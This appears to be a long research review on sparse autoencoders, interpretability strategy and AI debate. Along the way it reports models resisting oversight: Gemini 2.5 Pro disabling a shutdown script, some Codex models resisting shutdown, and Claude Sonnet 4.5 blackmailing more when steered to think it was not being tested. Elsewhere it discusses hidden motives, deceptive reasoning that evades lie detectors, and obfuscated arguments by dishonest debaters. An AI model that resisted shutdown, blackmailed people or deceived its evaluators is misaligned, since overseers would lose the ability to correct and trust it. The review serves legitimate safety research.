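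If such a feature is a circle of radius 1, an SAE can rebuild every point exactly using four latents that point right, up, left and down, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all four by the same angle keeps the reconstruction exact and the average penalty unchanged, so which four the SAE learns can depend on the random seed.

If only one latent may be active at a time, each has to cover a section of the circle. With four evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is about 18% of the squared length of the activation. With eight it is 5%, and with 16 it is 1.3%. The error keeps shrinking as latents are added but never reaches zero. A researcher who counted the latents would think that each larger dictionary contained new features, even though the model had only one circle.

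Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two solutions, with many redundant latents that each respond to an irregular part of the curve. They think this explains several earlier disappointing results. SAEs trained with different seeds would divide a curve differently, steering with one latent would push the activation off the curve, and a description of one latent would cover only a fragment of the concept. They think people were wrong to read latents one at a time.

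The reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found fit this explanation, though a shared region need not contain a curve. By Lakatos's standard, explaining known faults counts for little. More impressively, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by how often they were active together, and the groups revealed both known curves and new ones. They consider this method the best available for now, but unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things. Other researchers are building the idea into the dictionary itself, as in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

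If the days of the week form a circle, then not every concept is a single direction. Of the known faults, this fault counts most clearly against the core assumption in its usual form. But Bhalla and colleagues still model an activation as a sum, now of points on several curves and surfaces. If their results hold, researchers would have to revise the assumption but could still break activations down into readable parts.

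### Reconstruction error and a test with known answers

Google DeepMind's team lost patience with SAEs partly because their reconstruction error persisted. Some of the error may come from rare features that a larger dictionary would include. The rest may be something that no short sum of directions can express. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that some of the error does not break down into linear parts.

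Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what SAEs do when the assumption is true. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Some features were common and others extremely rare, as in real models. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once.

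All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. When the researchers made all the features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a closely related design that fixes only the average number of active latents, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

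This is strong evidence of a weakness in the method. A researcher who knew only that 29% of the variance was unexplained might have blamed the linear representation hypothesis, even though that hypothesis was true of this data. The difference in performance between designs also shows that the failure was avoidable, at least when features were equally common.

The test may be unusually hard in that it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had one active latent for every 14. But they argue that real data would be harder than the test, because real features are correlated. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, the TopK SAE again did best and the other designs did much worse.

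Nobody has found a way to eliminate reconstruction error on real models, and lowering it makes other faults worse. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents in a TopK SAE from 32 to 80, the variance explained rose from 86% to 90%, but the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. Larger dictionaries also reduce the error, but they increase absorption and share fewer latents between seeds. Persistent error is therefore only weak evidence against the assumption, and reducing it does little to show that an SAE has found the right features.

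### Random baselines on real models

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues instead trained SAEs while preventing them from learning one of their main parts. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move only slightly from their random starting points (to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In the third, the encoder's directions, which determine what activates each latent, stayed random. If the usual tests detect real features, a fully trained SAE should score far better on them than these restricted versions.

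The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the best one or five latents identify a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others, such as making the model's output place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
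|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions of latents were also nearly as accurate for the SAE that stayed near its random start (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, and a test that picks the best latents will find them.

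Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. In the table, different baselines come closest on probing and on causal editing, and none matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across all their comparisons, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

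The version that stays near its random start can also learn more than that description suggests, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to about 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves much less room to learn, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Those scores are still fairly close to the trained SAE's, so this objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

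The experiment mainly discredits the tests. A good score doesn't show that an SAE has found a model's features, even if the SAE has a new design. The experiment is weaker evidence against the method, because an SAE could have found real features that don't raise its scores. It also doesn't test whether a model's activity is made up of recoverable features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

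### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with the kind of check that had discredited saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues had instead randomised parts of the SAE.

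A language model wrote a description of each latent, based on text that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in other passages were the right ones. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained models were similar. As a control, the researchers replaced every token's input with fresh noise, so that a word had a different input each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

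A random network hasn't learned anything about language, but it still treats the same word similarly each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues confirmed that latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers handle more abstract concepts.

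A high description score doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. The method may be working correctly even on a random network, since the simple structure it finds there is real. Heap and colleagues say their result does not imply that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models. The result also doesn't test the core assumption, which is about what trained models represent. But it weakens one argument for that assumption, because people had taken readable latents as a sign that models represent information as readable features.

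Gerasimov and colleagues have since found that the stability of latents across seeds does distinguish a trained model from a random one. They compared SAEs from different seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on a random one. Many latents reappeared from run to run on the trained model, but the share of stable latents collapsed on the random one, even though many latents there still had accurate descriptions. Training evidently gives a model structure that SAEs can find repeatedly.

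### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned the core assumption in 2024, before leading the write-up of his team's negative results. Speaking only for himself, he thought there was good evidence for the weak claim that models represent some concepts as directions. He doubted the strong claim that all of a model's computation can be broken down into such directions, each of which people can understand on its own. If the strong claim were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

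Part of his argument is that concepts may have no natural smallest units. A model could represent "dog", or each breed of dog, or both, and it isn't obvious which of these would be the smallest unit. Even if a model computes with clear units, some may mean nothing outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a latent played a similar role in a model, someone who looked only at the texts that activated it would probably be unable to interpret it.

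His deeper objection, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations rated that move higher. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but perhaps no part of it contains the reason. Similarly, many animals behave as if they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside them represents that goal.

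If an AI system pursued a harmful goal in this way, even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for it, because the goal would exist only in the combined effect of many smaller dispositions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prove a model safe by checking all its features, but much less of a problem for someone who only wants to find examples of worrying behaviour. Smith, who was working on SAEs at the time, thought they could be useful even if the strong claim was false.

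These arguments are about what is possible and don't show that language models actually work this way. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. In some cases, researchers have found explicit latents, as Anthropic's did for the rhymes Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. The arguments also apply mainly to catalogues of activations. Parameter decomposition, which works on the weights, could in principle explain a disposition that no feature represents.

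Smith therefore doubted the strong assumption before his team ran its experiments on harmful requests. Absorption, trouble with rare features and instability across seeds can all occur when features are linear and sparse, so they gave him little further reason to reject the assumption. Curved features are better evidence against it, but only against the part that requires each feature to be a single direction.

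### Results that would separate the two readings

Researchers could learn more from a failure on a real model if they first showed that the tool works where the answer is known. In the invented example, one failure lowered group one's confidence in the assumption only from 0.8 to 0.74, because the group gave the tool just a 0.3 chance of being good. Suppose the tool had first recovered nearly all the features in realistic artificial data, including rare, correlated and hierarchical ones, and the group had raised that chance to 0.9 as a result. The same failure would then lower its confidence to about 0.53.

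| Test | Expected if the tool is immature | Expected if the strong assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take a design that recovers known features in realistic artificial data and apply it to real models | It clearly beats random baselines and finds features that affect the model's behaviour | It still fails on real models |
| Train on more data with larger dictionaries and many seeds | The same latents keep reappearing, and the error approaches zero | Only broader regions reappear, and the error levels off |
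| Allow curves or subspaces as dictionary entries | They have little advantage over single directions | They explain more with the same number of active entries |
| Look for the cause of a behaviour that researchers already understand | Better dictionaries contain the concepts involved | The weights explain the behaviour, but no feature stands for its goal or rule |

The third test could refute the claim that all features are single directions without ruling out the wider hope of a complete dictionary. The fourth bears on Smith's objection. Researchers could train a small model to follow a rule without any explicit representation of it, confirm from the weights how it does so, and then ask other people to find the rule using only dictionaries and the model's activations. If they failed, the experiment would show that a dictionary can miss it. To show that this matters for safety, researchers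 would also have to find such a case in a model that had learned the behaviour through ordinary training.

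## What counts as a fair test, and how soon a method must pay off

Researchers who agree about how much of SAEs' trouble comes from the tool and how much from the assumption behind it could still disagree about whether to keep working on SAEs. They may want SAEs for different jobs, some of which SAEs do well and others badly. They may also expect to have different amounts of time to get results, perhaps three years or twenty.

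### Known and unknown concepts

A few months after Google DeepMind's decision, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, sorted the published results by whether the researchers had known in advance which concept they wanted. In tests of detection, steering and unlearning, the researchers already had a concept in mind, such as finding mentions of dogs or making a model flatter users less, and SAEs mostly lost to simpler methods. SAEs did better when researchers were trying to discover the concept, as when they asked what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents at the end of a line of verse. An "unknown" concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't know that it predicts clicks.

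In the headline study, which Movva had led, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) and picked the latents that best predicted how many people engaged with a headline. A language model then described each of these latents, and the researchers treated the descriptions as hypotheses about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from rival methods, such as asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful.

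Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs do worse than other methods when the concept is known. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activation does, so a probe that uses the reconstruction is at a disadvantage. In steering, SAEs are compared with prompting, and developers have already trained models to do what a prompt asks. If nobody knows the concept, however, researchers can't label examples of it or ask for it in a prompt. An SAE then provides a list of latents that is short enough to search and precise enough to be useful. A latent for animals in general, for example, would not have shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning to end its line with "rabbit".

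Errors also do less harm in discovery. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 headlines are about protests and get 30% more clicks than the others. A latent is active on 60 of the protest headlines and on 10 others. It is a poor detector because it misses 40% of the protest headlines. But the headlines that activate it get about 26% more clicks than headlines that aren't about protests, and the rest get only about 1% more, so a researcher would notice the pattern. The researcher can then label all 1,000 headlines and measure the effect directly, without the latent.

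This check catches false leads, but it doesn't reveal concepts that the dictionary lacks. A researcher studying headlines can tolerate missing a few hypotheses, but for someone looking for a model's hidden goal, the missing concept may be the only one that matters.

DeepMind's team accepts the division between known and unknown concepts. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes an example of discovery from a project on why models make things up. The researchers came across latents that seemed to show whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The researchers had not used refusals to find the latents, so the effect was unlikely to be a product of how they searched.

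People who agree about all this can still disagree about how many important problems are of each kind. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who cares most about known concepts, for example in steering, would see no reason to give SAEs more attention.

### A new prediction or a retreat

By Lakatos's test, a repair to a theory after a failure should make new predictions, some of which come true. Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the failures and partly to explain them. The distinction also gives up something people had hoped SAEs would do. DeepMind's team says that in 2024 it "would certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as awareness of being tested.

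But discovery was the original purpose of SAEs, not an excuse made up after the other uses had failed. Before anyone had applied an SAE to a large language model, Elhage and colleagues already wanted to catch "unknown unknowns". Detection and steering were partly convenient ways to test the tool.

The distinction also leads to a testable prediction, because one can tell whether a task starts from a known concept before seeing whether SAEs outperform other methods on it. Some results fit the prediction. Peng and colleagues cite a December 2025 study, co-authored by Nanda, that used SAEs to find differences between different models' outputs. They also cite work that found surprising preferences in the human ratings developers use to train models, including high ratings for toxic responses.

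The clearest result against Peng and colleagues' distinction is from Anthropic's second auditing game, in which SAEs did not reliably help AI agents discover a hidden motive. SAEs have also sometimes worked well with known concepts. Some researchers have reported good results from steering with carefully chosen latents, and others found that SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, although DeepMind's team notes that the SAEs did worse on English-only data. Peng and colleagues reasonably don't rule out such successes, but this makes their distinction less predictive than it first seems.

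The successes are also stronger evidence about data than about models. An SAE can suggest good hypotheses about headlines even if its latents match nothing that a language model uses in its computation. Social scientists may have a useful new tool, but its success with headlines is weak evidence that an SAE would find a dangerous goal in a model, or that the core assumption is true. So far, the distinction explains most earlier results well but has had only modest success with new ones.

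### Useful results and correct explanations

Researchers trying to discover unknown things still need to know whether they are getting better at it. DeepMind's team starts from a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the team more confident that it was approaching the goal. One of the team's examples is Anthropic's first auditing game.

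A proxy task can also be a prediction. If researchers think they know why a model is behaving deceptively, they should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. The team does not want researchers to rely on evidence that makes sense only within interpretability. It would be more impressed by a finding that steering with a vector for test awareness increases how often a model blackmails people than by a finding that a latent appears to represent test awareness.

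The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, as in its own study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, and it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. This answered the team's question about Gemini without looking inside the model, though some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted in a later test by another group.

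In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao proposes more direct measures of understanding, including feature quality. To measure it, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, predict its activations from the explanation alone, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters. Goodfire used a similar test on neurons.

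Gao's other measure is circuit faithfulness, which tests whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In causal scrubbing, a strict version of this test, researchers swap activations between inputs wherever their explanation implies the swap should make no difference. If the model's performance falls, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

DeepMind's kind of test checks whether a method is useful, so a steering vector can pass it even if nobody understands why the vector works. DeepMind's team distrusts measures with no clear use because of its experience with reconstruction error. Gao's measures improve on reconstruction error by requiring a readable explanation to reproduce the model's performance, though an explanation can pass without being useful for anything else. And if it preserves 90% of the performance, researchers still have to ask what accounts for the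 other 10%.

Gao replies that a measure can be useful without being final. AI developers have no exact definition of general intelligence, but they have made very fast progress using imperfect benchmarks. Interpretability researchers can likewise make progress by passing gradually stricter tests, and they won't soon run out of them, because every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones.

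Both kinds of measure can become unreliable once people optimise for them, an objection known as Goodhart's law. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every carefully planned lie. Something similar has already happened with SAEs, where newer designs reduced reconstruction error but hardly improved probing.

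The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, to test on other kinds of data, and to change the proxy when it stops being useful. Gao similarly expects researchers to find flaws in the measures and replace them. This is good advice, but it depends on researchers noticing the problem in time. They can't compare a proxy task directly with the real goal if the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

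A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* said that researchers can sometimes get a secret out of a model by making it begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is", but that this may work only because today's models don't check for it. The commenter therefore preferred to train an artificial test model to recognize the trick and see which methods still work. Another participant replied that artificial models are acceptable for testing one narrow thing, but preferred a real model whenever it offered a good proxy.

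This disagreement also affects how people judge Gao's research. DeepMind's team worries that small or artificial models have quirks that won't carry over to commercial ones, so it expects a stronger justification for work on them. Gao's sparse transformers are both small and artificial. Gao accepts this because researchers can use them to learn how to explain a network completely.

### Two lessons from Claude Sonnet 4.5

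Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic have drawn different lessons from the same successful work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests rose from 0% to about 8% when Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness.

More realistic tests would have been hard to make, partly because the model could recognise text written by a language model. Nanda describes a vector that was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said it was in a test and on one that said it was talking to a real user. Subtracting this vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested.

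Another possible explanation for the rise in misaligned behaviour is that the vector also contains something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers should check for it.

For DeepMind's team, the case shows the value of choosing a good proxy task and trying simple methods. A simple vector worked, SAEs did no better, and nobody needed a full account of the model. This is further evidence that SAEs are not especially good for steering, but much weaker evidence about discovery, because the researchers already had the concept of test awareness in mind. Gao's main worry also applies to the vector, since people who don't know why it works can't tell when it will stop working.

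Lindsey emphasises how the team found the result. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more often. This suggested that they had found something, but aiming for more blackmail would have spoiled the measurement. Getting the model to stop mentioning tests was a more obvious target, but it wasn't enough, because several vectors did this completely without making the model blackmail anyone. The researchers had to keep experimenting to find out what was going on.

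Lindsey therefore finds objective tasks useful for confirming a discovery but not very helpful for making one. Another project that Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The researchers tried things without a clear goal for a month or two, and eventually noticed that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent that character. This gave them their first tasks to try, such as making the model harder to jailbreak by keeping its activations high along that direction.

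DeepMind's team aims to explore for about two weeks, then look for a task that would confirm its findings. If there isn't one, it recommends extending the time at most once. Under a strict version of this rule, the Assistant project might have ended before its main discovery. The team accepts that Lindsey's approach has worked unusually well, which it attributes to good judgement and early access to new models and private training data. In such a setting, it says, "there's a high chance there's something interesting out there". Most researchers don't have that access, so they are more likely to spend months finding nothing.

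### How much time is left

DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive that soon. If it does, today's models are also likely to be better stand-ins for the systems that matter. A commenter who defended ambitious interpretability in response to Gao also had a ten-year horizon, but considered an approach promising if it could lead somewhere by the end of that period. DeepMind's team wants signs of progress along the way, and would want them even if AGI were 20 years off.

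An invented example shows how much the expected timing can matter. A quick project has a 0.8 chance of producing a benefit worth 1. A slow project has only a 0.2 chance of success, but success would be worth 10. It takes eight years and is useful only if it finishes before the AI systems it is meant to make safe arrive. If $t$ is the probability that it finishes in time, the expected benefits are

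$$\text{quick} = 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8, \qquad \text{slow} = 0.2 \times 10 \times t = 2t.$$

The slow project is the better choice if $t$ is more than 0.4. A group that puts $t$ at 0.7 expects a benefit of 1.4 from the slow project and should choose it, while a group that puts $t$ at 0.2 expects only 0.4 and should choose the quick one. The two groups should choose differently even though they agree on how likely each project is to succeed and what success would be worth.

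AI labour could change the calculation. If AI systems did most of the work and reduced the eight years to two, the second group might raise $t$ to 0.6. The slow project would then be worth 1.2, and both groups would choose it. Cammarata, whose recent work on neurons relied heavily on AI tools, predicted in a post quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* that ambitious interpretability would be solved in time, "as automated scientists keep improving".

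*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 reply to both Nanda's team and Gao, proposes using AI labour by training an AI assistant on a task that requires it to learn about another model's internals, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its activations. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers questions using only the list. More data and computing power should make the assistant better. In the essay's view, sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition.

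The proposal takes something from each side, since anyone can check the assistant's predictions and predicting well should require thorough knowledge of the model. But the assistant has this knowledge, and people get only the part that the list conveys. AI labour also makes the choice of measure more important, because thousands of agents trying to score well on a bad measure would exploit its faults much faster than a few people could.

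The prospect of cheap AI labour is also a reason to postpone some slow work, unless starting now would make that labour more useful. The same defender of ambitious interpretability thought an early start might do so. Anthropic's team has chosen a shorter horizon for much of its own research. In December 2026, Lindsey put medium-term work at 6 to 18 months, far less than DeepMind's ten years, and gave reasons that were mostly about problems models are already causing.

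### What a group has and what others are doing

How much work a method takes depends on what a group has already built. DeepMind's team recommends starting with simple techniques, but says that researchers who already have cross-layer transcoders and can easily make attribution graphs should use them as a standard tool. Anthropic had both, so applying dictionary learning to a new problem might take its researchers little extra work, while another group would first have to train the dictionaries. A group without much computing power has more reason to use probes and steering vectors, even if it is equally optimistic about SAEs.

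A group could also stop working on SAEs only because many people already study them, since one more researcher usually adds less to a crowded area than to a neglected one. DeepMind's team still thinks it is important to break activations into useful parts, and remains interested in SAE research that helps uncover scheming. But it says this work is not very neglected, and that a newcomer could much more easily have a large effect by studying models that reason at length.

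The team is less sure that too many people are trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It calls this a fair objection but finds the numbers hard to judge. Private money is now available for some of this work. In February 2026, Goodfire announced a funding round that valued the company at 1.25 billion dollars. It raised 150 million dollars, according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), although the headline gives 125 million. Investors are paying partly for discovery, as Goodfire had used interpretability to find a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers in a biological model.

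That gives other groups less reason to duplicate Goodfire's work, but its investors may not want to pay for the research that matters most for safety. A commenter on Gao's essay was pleased that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different approaches, as long as both kept publishing. On this view, competent groups should sometimes choose differently even when they agree about the evidence.

### Breakthroughs that nobody could have planned

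The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin disagreed most strongly with DeepMind's team. The commenter thought that asking how research will make a difference, and whether it will within ten years, turns people away from the curiosity that leads to deep discoveries. In later replies, the commenter wrote that engineering may reduce the danger without anyone knowing beforehand that it will, whereas science that succeeded in explaining something fundamental about intelligence would let people know in advance that their solution worked.

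Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Monitoring models' written reasoning, for example, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could prove beforehand that it would. A third person pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, though its own members disagree about how much. But it thinks too many researchers already follow their curiosity, because that is what many of them enjoy most. It also says that the hard part is identifying the great ideas, since a researcher who perseveres with the wrong idea can waste months.

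Gao's position lies between the two. Gao thinks open-ended exploration is unusually good at producing breakthroughs, but also wants a field to get regular feedback from experiments. Gao and DeepMind's team agree that research needs feedback, but disagree about whether a better explanation is enough or must also be useful for something.

### Incentives and past investment

Incentives may explain some of these choices better than arguments do. DeepMind's team considers whether it became pragmatic because it needs to be useful to Google, but denies this, saying that it has a lot of freedom and that people outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach. The team also admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards sophisticated techniques that are satisfying to work on. That bias would have favoured SAEs over steering vectors.

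According to Gao's essay, a different problem is that nobody wants to publish a circuit that looks no more impressive than an earlier one, even if it passes a stricter test. Gao wants the field to value rigour more. Hendrycks, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision*, blamed the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability partly on a culture of "genius worship". He offered little evidence for this, and he said a surprising number of readers disagreed.

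People who have spent years on a method may be reluctant to give it up, but there is little reason to think that this decided how long each lab kept working on SAEs. DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and still stopped prioritising them. Anthropic had also put a lot of work into them and continued for longer, which could reflect reluctance or simply a sensible use of tools it had already built. Its researchers have since published results unfavourable to SAEs and changed their priorities.

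## AI debate: the same dispute in another research agenda

Researchers have had a similar dispute about AI debate, which is part of the scalable oversight agenda. That agenda aims to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that people can't check by themselves. In a debate, two AI models argue about the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Developers train the models to win.

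### A game that should reward honesty

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In one of their examples, two models advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until it reaches a statement they can assess, rather than compare every destination. The debate is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

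Debate's core assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Another of the paper's examples, here with small numbers, shows why this might be true. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, but Alice claims there are 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The second count is wrong, so Bob asks her to split that half again. After about seven splits, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. Doubling the range adds only one more split.

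Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. A judge with limited time can check an answer directly only if it comes with a short proof. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class containing every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They called the theorem an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people. In their small experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

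Later that year, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues raised two questions that have since caused problems for debate: whether the core assumption holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others reported on debates about physics problems in which people played all the roles. They had closed several loopholes. For example, dishonest debaters had used ambiguous words and chosen the meaning later, so the rules now let opponents question them about what they meant. But the researchers couldn't stop dishonest debaters from making what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that nobody could locate.

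*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors efficiently. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range in which the smaller factor would lie into, say, ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can only guess which. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that part into ten again. His chance of guessing correctly six rounds in a row is one in a million.

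The judge can't simply side with Bob, because honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps. The judge thinks it equally likely that every step is right or that exactly one is wrong, and has time to check five. A flawed argument passes this check 95% of the time, so passing raises the judge's confidence only from 50% to about 51%. If a flawed argument had to contain 20 wrong steps, it would pass only about 32% of the time, and passing would raise the judge's confidence to about 76%.

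Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be relied on only for arguments that are small enough to check or robust enough to survive many errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. The 2018 theorem was still correct, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, refuting a lie can be far harder than telling it, which undermined debate's core assumption. The problem also affected amplification, another scalable oversight method, in which AI systems answer a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. Barnes and Christiano kept the wider aim and turned to ways of trusting what models learn from data when no step-by-step argument is available.

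### Debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether debate helps people answer questions about stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Writers who had read a story argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and chose short quotations as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the two answers. They did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

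Parrish and colleagues didn't think this was strong evidence against debate. They suggested that debate might need several turns, since the two writers hadn't responded to each other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which writers added counter-arguments and judges had five minutes. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% of the time without either, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their explanation for the earlier result had therefore led to a prediction that failed.

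In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues got the opposite result with questions from the same collection. They attributed this to three differences, according to Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In their debates, the judge chose when to stop, could ask questions, and could not read the story at all. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), also hid the story and found that debate between AI models helped both human and AI judges. Accuracy improved as the debaters became more persuasive, which was encouraging because critics had feared it would fall.

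Hiding the story from the judge may explain much of the improvement. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave AI judges the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking of arguments. This fits the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which the quotations helped but the arguments didn't.

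The 2022 failures were mostly due to implementation, because different experiments succeeded with the same kind of question. But those successes supported only the narrower claim that a debater is useful when it can quote a document hidden from the judge. A judge overseeing a very capable AI system may have all the documents and still not understand them.

### Scoring doubts instead of locating flaws

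Theorists meanwhile tried to repair the core assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which gave up much of the efficiency that had made debate attractive.

Prover–estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the short path through a long argument. It works as follows:

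1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong. Bob does not have to find the flaw.

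In the example of the large number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten parts contains a factor and that he has no idea which. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

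Alice gains nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she makes few claims at each step.

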